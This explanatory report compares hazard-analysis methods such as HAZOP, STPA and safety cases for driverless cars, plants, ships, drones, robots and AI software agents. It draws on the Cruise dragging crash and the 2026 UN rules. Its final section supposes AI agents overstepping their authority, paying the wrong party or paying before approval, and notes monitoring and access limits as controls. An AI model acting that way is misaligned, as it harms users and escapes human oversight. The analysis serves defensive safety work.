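On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph and stopped with her underneath. Less than a tenth of a second later it moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

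Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, together with a partly redacted technical report by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Just before the impact, the lidars used to locate the pedestrian could detect only her raised leg, and the software wrongly concluded that she was at the side of the car. The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but its rules for a side collision required it to pull over to the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but a map error kept the software from detecting this, so the car drove on.

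The car pulled over under collision rules that treated anything other than a vehicle or large object as a possible pedestrian. Because these rules already allowed for the car having hit someone, the software's failure to recognise a person consistently did not cause the pullover.

The rows below show how a HAZOP team could have recorded the hazard. They are a reconstruction after the event.

| Parameter and guide word | Deviation | Consequence | Possible action |
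|---|---|---|---|
| Place of impact, other than | The software records a frontal collision as a side collision | The car pulls over with a person underneath | Stay still until a remote operator has checked |
| Position in the road, other than | The map mislabels the edge of the lane | The car moves although it has no need to | Check the map against the cameras |
| None: the car pulls over after a real side collision, as intended | No deviation | A cyclist who has fallen in front of a rear wheel is run over | Change the rule |

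The last row shows that the design intent was unsafe even when the diagnosis was correct. STPA analysts would reach this finding more directly by asking when pulling over is hazardous.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reports that Cruise staff later described the sequence of events with phrases such as "insane hypothetical". A HAZOP team could have found the hazard by asking where a person might be after any collision, without having to imagine the Nissan. "Under the car" is an ordinary answer. It is less clear whether a team would have asked, since Cruise was under public criticism at the time for cars that stopped and blocked traffic. Koopman suspects that this pressure encouraged the design. A team worried about blocked streets might have listed the pullover as a safeguard.

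In a safety case, the dragging contradicts a claim such as "after a collision, the car reaches a minimal risk condition without causing further injury". Koopman points out that a minimal risk condition is a stable stopped state, and the risk need not be minimal. Tests showing that a car reliably reaches the outermost lane would support the claim that it reaches this state, but would provide little evidence that it avoids causing further injury on the way.

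Whether the first impact contradicts a claim depends on the claim's wording. A claim that the car matches a reasonable human driver is not contradicted, because Exponent judged that such a driver would probably not have avoided the impact. But the impact contradicts a claim that the car brakes as soon as someone enters its lane, because the pedestrian landed in the lane 0.78 s before impact and the car sent its brake command only 0.25 s before. Exponent calculated that a command at 0.78 s would have avoided contact. Its summary adds that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan hitting the pedestrian. This is hard to reconcile with the calculation, because the Nissan hit her 2.9 s before the Cruise car did.

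Koopman mainly recommends that the car stay still after a collision until the position of every vulnerable road user is clear, including anyone underneath. Remote operators had video and sound within five seconds, but the car was already pulling over. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) also argues that waiting for their confirmation could have prevented the dragging. Waiting leaves a stopped car in traffic, which is also dangerous, but a few seconds' delay would rarely add as much risk as driving over someone.

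Cruise kept its fleet running after the collision. According to Koopman, the chief executive called the collision an "extremely rare event" and weighed it against the company's overall record. That reasoning suits a claim about how often cars crash, which one event changes only a little, but not a claim about what a car does after hitting someone, because every car with the same rule could repeat the mistake. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* dates the company's own pause to 26 October. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November. NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, quotes Cruise as describing the defect as pulling over when the car should have stayed still.

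### Waymo's school-bus recall

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing the road. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its driving software because its cars could pass such buses. In Atlanta, one car stopped and then drove around the bus. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported further illegal passes after Waymo updated the software to correct the problem.

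With hindsight, this hazard fits easily into a HAZOP row. The node is the car's response to a stopped school bus, the parameter is the length of the stop, and the guide word is "less", meaning that the car stops but sets off before the red lights go out. STPA's fourth kind of unsafe control action, stopping an action too soon, covers the same hazard. Traffic law already describes the danger, so a team would have needed much less imagination to identify it than to foresee the Cruise collision. Waymo may well have had such a row in its worksheet and still had software that handled the hazard badly.

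The original illegal passes contradict the claim that the cars obey the law around school buses, and the passes after the update contradict a separate claim, that the update corrected the problem. That second claim needs its own evidence. If, for example, the old software illegally passed one in 200 stopped buses, the zero-failure formula shows that the developer would need 598 encounters without an illegal pass to establish with 95% confidence that the new rate is lower. Cars running an update released in July would encounter few school buses until September.

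Waymo's low injury rate could not have revealed that its cars were passing school buses illegally, because a car can do this many times without hitting a child. A count of illegal passes is a better safety performance indicator (SPI). The company also needs outside reports, such as those from bus cameras, because software that fails to recognise a bus's signals may not record a violation.

### Dynamic safety cases and rare harms

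A dynamic safety case is one that developers keep up to date with data from operation. Wagner and Carlan, who call theirs "live", also want software to check claims against the latest evidence automatically. A manager could then learn this week, rather than at the next annual review, that the evidence no longer supports the claim about porters.

Such a system can be wrong if the data it receives is wrong. The Cruise car's software recorded a side collision, so an automatic feed that relied on that diagnosis would have misreported the accident. People had better information than the software, since a remote operator in Arizona had heard the bumps and a contractor in San Francisco photographed a trail of blood, but Cruise first labelled the collision minor. A message explaining that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath reached Cruise's crisis team at 3:45 a.m., more than six hours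 after the collision.

Even with perfect reporting, data on serious harm are scarce. Insurance Journal (2023) quotes Cruise's estimate that, without the software update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise had driven a little over five million. If its estimate was right, the chance of at least one such collision in five million miles was between about 5% and 39%. Several years without one would therefore have been quite likely even with the dangerous rule in place.

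A simple way to update an estimate shows how little clean miles contribute. Suppose the developer's analysis before launch suggests one such collision in 50 million miles, and the developer gives that estimate the same weight as 50 million miles of driving with one collision. After *m* million more miles with *k* collisions, the estimated rate per million miles is

(1 + *k*)/(50 + *m*).

Five million miles without a collision change the estimate from one collision in 50 million miles to one in 55 million. One collision in the same distance changes it to one in 27.5 million instead. The number in the safety case therefore remains mostly the developer's original judgement for a long time, although a display that updates every day may make it look like a measurement.

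Frequent releases make it even harder to observe rare collisions in any one version. If a fleet drives a million miles with each version, a collision that happens once every 10 million to 100 million miles has only a 1% to 10% chance of occurring before the next release. Combining miles from several versions is easier to justify for a written rule, such as pulling over after a side collision, than for a network that changes with each retraining.

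Leading SPIs provide more data. Koopman notes that the Cruise car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be clear in time. A developer could count such accelerations every day. It is less certain how well they predict injuries. Wagner and Carlan would find out by continually comparing predictions with outcomes, which again requires data on rare harm.

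Some SPIs do not need that comparison. For example, a developer can set a threshold of zero for cases where a car moves after a collision before anyone has established where the people are. The developer can check this after every minor bump with a bollard or another car. Such bumps are far more common than serious injuries, and one breach is enough to show that the rule has to change.

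## Which methods suit which systems

Which methods will work on a system depends largely on how completely its engineers can write down the design intent, how open its surroundings are, whether it can stop safely, and how often its software changes. The ratings below are judgements about typical systems, so they may not fit a particular machine.

| System | Written design intent | Surroundings | Safe stop | Software changes |
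|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plant with a learned controller inside fixed limits | Nearly complete | Closed | Usually, through a set shutdown sequence | Rare |
| Quarry machines working together | Mostly complete | Closed, with few people | Usually, but a stopped machine can block others | Occasional |
| Ship | Partial | Sparse at sea, crowded in port | Slow, and dependent on depth and weather | Occasional |
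| Drone | Mostly complete for the flight, less so for landing | Open | Only by landing | Frequent |
| Robot near people | Depends on the task | A shared room or workplace | Depends on the task | Varies |
| Driverless taxi | Partial | Open | Depends on where it stops | Every few weeks |
| AI software agent | Slight | Very open | Engineers can cut its access but not undo its actions | Frequent |

HAZOP suits systems whose design intent engineers can write down nearly in full, because the team can then recognise most deviations from it and the worksheet gives a safety case good support. If engineers can write down only part of the intent, STPA is a better starting point for the whole system because it does not use that intent as its baseline. No list of situations is complete for a system that operates in an open environment, so its safety case also has to rely on varied tests and on monitoring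 in operation. If the software changes often, it helps if the safety case links each claim to its evidence, so that engineers can see what a new release affects.

Developers should first consider whether the system can stop safely, because a safe stop can make the other properties matter less. Suppose a warehouse robot arm has a learned grasping program that its maker updates every week. If a light curtain cuts the arm's power before anyone can reach it, the engineers can concentrate on the curtain, the brakes and the parcels the arm might throw. A car in traffic has no equivalent safe stop, since cutting its power may cause a crash.

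### Road vehicles

A driverless taxi is difficult on all four counts. Traffic law supplies part of the design intent, such as stopping for a school bus, but leaves much of it to judgement, such as how much room to give a wobbling cyclist. The taxi keeps encountering new people and objects, and a stop that is safe in a side street may be dangerous on a motorway.

For such a vehicle, it is sensible to start by applying STPA, or Kramer's hybrid of STPA and HAZOP, to the whole service, including remote operators and passengers. The team can then use the guide words for perception to find causes in the sensors and their software. The developer can use AMLAS to organise the test evidence for learned detectors, and safety performance indicators to detect when a claim no longer holds.

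Other road vehicles need a different emphasis. For a vehicle that stays in a fenced depot, developers can restrict where people walk and apply a few HAZOP guide words to each function. For a car that hands control back to its driver on a motorway, STPA is most useful for analysing the handover.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) voted for two sets of rules on automated driving. One is a global technical regulation under a 1998 treaty whose parties include the United States, China and Canada. The other is UN Regulation No. 185, under a 1958 treaty that the EU, Japan and South Korea apply. *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (Inside Global Tech, 2026), a law firm's overview written shortly before the vote, explains that a UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it and that those countries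 recognise each other's approvals. A global technical regulation is a template that each country may adopt, change or ignore.

Both cover vehicles at SAE Level 3 and above. A manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It needs a safety management system, which authorities audit, and a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence. It must also test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and report safety problems after release. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafting group's Japanese co-chair said in March that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

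*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) helps explain the choice of method, using an earlier UN regulation on automated lane keeping. An inspector can test whether a car keeps a specified following distance. Where a requirement has no fixed measure, the manufacturer has to show how the system responds in relevant scenarios and support its argument with figures.

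The rules base hazard identification mainly on scenarios. Inside Global Tech expects regulators to audit the manufacturer's scenario analysis to check that it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, adds that the draft covers normal, critical and failure situations, as well as the boundaries of the operating domain. Neither account mentions a compulsory method of hazard analysis. HAZOP suits failure situations, but a critical situation can arise without any failure, so a manufacturer also needs SOTIF analysis or STPA.

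People could disagree about whether an event was "reasonably foreseeable", such as a Cruise robotaxi dragging a pedestrian in San Francisco. A regulator who sees only the final list of scenarios cannot tell how thoroughly the manufacturer looked for them. HAZOP or STPA records would help, especially if they include the possibilities that the team considered and rejected.

Some provisions are much more specific. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the American car industry, quotes the draft global regulation as requiring a vehicle to remain stationary after a collision "unless directed by a road safety agent". A Cruise car that obeyed this rule would not have dragged the pedestrian. The Alliance objects that such agents may be slow to arrive in some places. Koopman's less strict rule lets the car move once everyone nearby has been located, which would reduce this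 problem.

The Alliance also objects to the requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions", because sensors can be blocked, cars need distance to stop, and other road users are unpredictable. The last reason is the weakest, since a car that brakes correctly for someone who runs into the road has arguably not caused the collision. But no amount of testing can show that a car will never cause one. A safety case can more realistically support the draft's general standard, that the vehicle is free from unreasonable safety risks.

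Both organisations want a clearer definition of the human benchmark. If one manufacturer models a careful driver with a reaction time of 0.75 s and another uses 1.5 s, the second driver travels 10.4 m further before braking from 50 km/h (13.9 m/s). A car could match one model but not the other, so the safety case has to justify the choice of model as well as report the result.

These comments are about a January draft. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the final amendments to Regulation 185 mostly corrected numbering and punctuation, but they also changed the requirements for fallback and data recording.

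### When the rules take effect

Reports give different dates because the two instruments follow different procedures, and at least one report does not match the legal notice. All About Industries' *UN Releases Regulations for Autonomous Vehicles* expected the global regulation to take effect immediately on adoption. This is only narrowly true because, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), WP.29's vote formally establishes the regulation, but each country then starts its own process for adopting all or part of it. A country that decides it cannot adopt the regulation must explain why in writing. The vote alone therefore places no duty on an American manufacturer.

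UN News (2026) expected entry into force in roughly a month. For Regulation 185, the notice from the treaty's depositary determines the date. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's parties of the draft on 30 July 2026. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, the regulation will be adopted and enter into force on the same day, at the end of January 2027. It will not apply to parties that have objected or given notice that they will not apply it from that date.

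WP.29 will consider the guidance in November 2026 and may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). A draft from May 2026 explains the requirements for safety cases and management systems without adding obligations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Authorities could therefore spend about two months assessing safety cases under Regulation 185 before there is an agreed interpretation.

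GlobalAutoRegs reports that China published a mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles on 30 July 2026. It will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. In the EU, an earlier regulation on fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, already requires manufacturers to document that their systems are free of unreasonable safety risks.

### Who checks a road vehicle's safety case

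Under Regulation 185, an authority reviews the safety case before approving the vehicle. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator, NHTSA, mostly investigates defects afterwards. Consumer Reports warns that a safety case in this system could become a self-attestation unless it is independently assessed. It suggests that NHTSA either evaluate the claims itself or require outside experts to do so.

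The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supports the global regulation but opposes detailed rules on companies' internal processes. It argues that assessing these processes depends on individual judgement, that third-party review does not resolve this problem, and that outside testers may lack the necessary skill. Reviewers disagree about safety arguments, but the manufacturer's own engineers also rely on judgement and have a commercial reason to reach a favourable conclusion. The Alliance's objections are better reasons to train reviewers and give them full access than to do without them.

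The organisations also differ over reporting. The Alliance complains that a threshold of "medical attention" could include someone who buys a bandage, and that a minor bump can disable a sensor and leave a car needing a tow. Consumer Reports wants more context, including whether the car had left its operating domain and whether a remote operator was involved. It also wants the miles driven, because otherwise ten crashes in one million miles would look the same as ten in 100 million.

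Frequent software changes affect approval as well as the safety case. NHTSA can exempt vehicles from some federal safety standards, and it used to fix the conditions of an exemption for the vehicle's whole life. *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (NHTSA, 2026) explains that fixed conditions suit automated driving badly, because a service may start slowly in a small area and later expand. NHTSA now issues a separate operational authorisation that it can change. This approach fits a safety case that grows with the operating domain, provided that NHTSA asks for new evidence at each expansion and is as ready to tighten the conditions as to relax them.

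### A chemical plant with a learned controller

HAZOP fits well when a learned controller can act only within fixed limits. Suppose such a controller adjusts the feed and cooling water of a reactor to keep it near 80 °C. The reaction runs out of control at 110 °C, so a separate safety system, with its own thermometer and no learned parts, stops the feed and fully opens the cooling valve at 95 °C.

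The HAZOP team can assume that the controller may set any permitted value and check whether the safety system can still keep the process safe, so the team does not have to predict what the controller will do. In this example, the shutdown takes a minute to act, and material already in the reactor can then raise the temperature by up to 8 °C.

| Controller's choice | Rise before the shutdown acts | Highest temperature |
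|---|---|---|
| Maximum feed, normal cooling | 4 °C | 107 °C |
| Normal feed, minimum cooling | 4 °C | 107 °C |
| Maximum feed, minimum cooling | 12 °C | 115 °C |

A team that considers one deviation at a time would find both single changes acceptable and could miss the dangerous combination. An experienced operator would probably never choose it, but the controller might. The engineers could prevent it with a limit that allows a high feed only when the cooling flow is also high. If the controller adjusts *k* values, there are 2ᵏ combinations of their minimum and maximum settings. A team can discuss the four combinations for two values, but engineers would have to simulate the 1,024 for ten. They would also have to check values in between, because some reactions are most dangerous away from the extremes.

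The worksheet may also omit how often the plant relies on its safety system. Suppose the system fails one time in 100 when needed, and human operators need it once in ten years. The expected rate is one failure in 1,000 years. A controller that saves energy by running closer to the limit might need the safety system every month, which would raise the expected rate to 12 × 0.01 = 0.12 failures a year, or about one every eight years. The HAZOP row would be identical in both cases, so the safety case needs a limit on how often the controller may trigger a shutdown.

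The US process safety rule accepts HAZOP, but assuming that the learned controller could output any value within its limits is an engineering judgement. That assumption works only if the controller cannot change those limits or the safety system.

### Quarry machines working together

In a driverless quarry, haulers carry rock from a loader to a crusher, and a control program assigns their missions. Fences keep the public out, and engineers can specify most intended movements. Many of the remaining hazards come from interactions between machines. Muram, Javed and Punnekkat studied these interactions with HAZOP and fault trees.

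The amount of analysis depends on how the machines communicate. Eight haulers that communicate only with the control program have eight links to analyse. If every hauler can also communicate directly with every other, that adds 28 links. With twelve haulers, it adds 66.

STPA is a useful addition because the control program acts on stored data about the site. If a hauler travelling at 8 m/s last reported its position 3 s ago, it may now be 24 m further on. The program could then send another hauler into a junction that its data wrongly shows as empty, even though both vehicles carry out their commands correctly.

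Stopping every machine after a loss of radio contact is usually safe, but a loaded hauler on a slope still depends on its brakes, and a stopped hauler could block the way out before blasting. The main gap is responsibility for the whole site. If two makers supply the haulers, each may assume in its safety case that the other's machine will give way. SACE covers only one system at a time, so the quarry operator needs a separate argument for how the machines work together.

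### Ships

STPA suits ships because several people and programs may share control, including the ship's navigation software, a remote operator, any crew still aboard and the crews of other vessels. It combines well with CHAZOP because analysts can use STPA to examine who decides to change course and CHAZOP to examine the signals that carry the decision to the rudder and engines.

Maritime collision regulations supply only part of the design intent. They require a ship to act "in ample time" and with regard to "good seamanship", terms that experienced officers understand but programmers cannot easily quantify.

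The guide word "late" can also cover delays of very different lengths. A ship at 15 knots (7.7 m/s) travels only 15 m during a 2 s satellite delay, but 2.3 km if a remote operator who is watching several ships takes five minutes to notice an alarm. A CHAZOP of the communication link would identify the satellite delay, but analysts would find the operator's delay only if they included the operator's workload in the study.

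A ship cannot quickly come to a safe stop. The manoeuvring standards of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, generally allow a ship to travel up to 15 times its own length in an emergency stop, which is 3 km for a 200 m ship. Once stopped, it may drift, and it can anchor only where the water is shallow enough. The safety case therefore has to cover what the ship does for hours after a failure.

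In June 2025, the IMO scheduled a voluntary code for autonomous ships for May 2026 and a mandatory code to enter into force in January 2032. Until a mandatory code applies, owners depend largely on national authorities and classification societies, the bodies that certify ships' construction and equipment. The main gap is that autonomous ships have too little operating experience to check the hazard analyses against.

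### Drones

Drone operators in Europe commonly use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which an international group of aviation authorities developed. SORA starts from the flight rather than the aircraft's components. The operator:

1. describes the flight
2. finds a ground risk class from the drone's size and speed and the number of people below
3. finds an air risk class from the chance of meeting crewed aircraft
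4. combines the two into an assurance level from I to VI
5. provides evidence that becomes more demanding as the level rises

Consider a delivery drone that is 2 m across and flies at 20 m/s where crewed aircraft are rare. Under SORA 2.5, a route over a suburb with 3,000 people per square kilometre has a ground risk class of 6 and needs assurance level V, before the operator claims credit for measures such as a parachute. Over farmland with 40 people per square kilometre, the class falls to 4 and the level to III. The operator can therefore reduce the evidence required by changing the route, without changing the drone's software.

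Classifying flights by ground risk suits drones because the harm from a crash depends heavily on who is underneath. Authorities can also ask for less evidence when a flight endangers few people. But the ground risk class gives little information about why the drone might crash or land badly. For example, a learned program that chooses landing sites could mistake a trampoline for a lawn, and assessors could not detect that problem from the population figure.

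The drone's operator or manufacturer should therefore add a HAZOP of functions such as choosing a landing site, using the guide words "other than" for the wrong surface and "late" for a person who appears during the descent. The drone can hover while it rechecks the site, but only as long as its battery lasts. Learned components also need their own test evidence, which SORA does not replace.

### Robots near people

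For industrial robots, engineers usually combine the risk assessment in ISO 10218, the safety standard for these robots, with protective measures such as stopping the robot before a person comes too close. They can calculate the distance needed when the movements are simple. Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 m/s while the robot moves towards them at 1 m/s. The robot takes 0.1 s to react and then 0.3 s to stop, travelling 0.15 m as it stops. In those 0.4 s, the person covers 0.64 m and the robot covers 0.25 m, so the robot must start to react when they are at least 0.89 m apart, plus a margin for measurement errors.

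Stopping the robot does not work as a protection when its task requires contact with a person. If Guiochet's robotic walker stops halfway through helping a patient stand, the patient may fall. HAZOP-UML suits such robots because it covers the person's actions as well as the robot's, but the team has to consider conditions such as poor light separately.

HAZOP leaves a greater gap when a robot accepts open instructions. Engineers can draw a use case for helping a patient stand, but a household robot told to "clear the table" could find a candle, a knife or a sleeping cat there. Developers can still apply HAZOP to the robot's movements, grip force and speed, but they need STPA or scenario analysis for its choice of action. They also need strict limits on force and speed for situations that these analyses have not covered.

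### AI software agents

An AI software agent uses a language model to carry out tasks through other programs, such as reading email, writing code or making payments. Researchers have proposed safety cases for the most capable AI models, and in September 2026 OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. In a safety case, a developer could argue that a model lacks the ability to cause serious harm, or that monitoring and restricted access would prevent such harm even if the model attempted it.

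A HAZOP is harder to set up for an AI agent. The same model may plan a task, carry it out and check the result, so these activities do not form separate nodes the way a robot's planner and motor controller do. The design intent may be a single sentence, such as "arrange my trip to Lisbon", which leaves unclear whether the agent may cancel another meeting or share a passport number.

The connections to other programs make better nodes, because engineers can specify what should pass through them. For a payment tool, "more" could mean paying too much, "other than" paying the wrong person, and "early" paying before the user has approved. Identifying these deviations leads to controls such as spending limits and confirmation by a person. The deviations do not cover a harmful plan whose steps are each permitted, such as collecting private details from several sources and combining them.

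Cutting off the agent's access stops further actions but does not recall a sent email or reverse every payment. STPA can help the developer decide which actions need approval before the agent takes them. The recommendation to use HAZOP on the agent's tools and STPA on its authority is a judgement based on other kinds of system, and it needs testing on agents.

### Combinations by system

The table distinguishes between legal requirements, methods that researchers have demonstrated, and this report's own judgements. A regulation may require a hazard analysis or a safety case without requiring the combination in the second column. A published case shows that a team could use a method, but it does not show that the method found every hazard.

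| System | Suggested combination | Main gap | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxi | STPA or a hybrid for the whole service, HAZOP for perception, AMLAS, a full safety case and monitoring | Unknown scenarios, and independent review in self-certifying countries | Regulation 185 for the safety case, once in force; published cases for the separate methods; judgement for the combination |
| Car that hands over to a driver | STPA for the handover, SOTIF analysis and a safety case | Whether the driver is ready | Regulation 185 for the safety case at Level 3, once in force; judgement for STPA |
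| Vehicle in a fenced depot | HAZOP of functions, with restricted access for people | Hazards specific to one situation | Published case |
| Chemical plant with a learned controller | HAZOP, fixed limits and an independent shutdown system | Combined settings and frequent shutdowns | US regulation for the hazard analysis, with HAZOP as one option; judgement for the learned controller |
| Quarry machines | HAZOP of messages, fault trees and STPA for the site | Responsibility for the machines as a group | Published case for HAZOP with fault trees; judgement for adding STPA |
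| Ship | STPA for shared control, with CHAZOP for signals | Little operating experience and no quick safe stop | Published cases for each method; judgement for combining them |
| Drone | SORA for the flight, with HAZOP and tests for learned functions | Causes inside learned software | European regulation for the risk assessment, with SORA as an accepted method; judgement for HAZOP |
| Robot near people | ISO 10218 for industrial robots; HAZOP-UML where people and robots share a task | Open instructions, and tasks in which stopping is unsafe | An industry standard and published cases |
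| AI software agent | HAZOP of its tools, STPA of its authority and a safety case | Unclear nodes and design intent | Proposals for the safety case; judgement for HAZOP and STPA |
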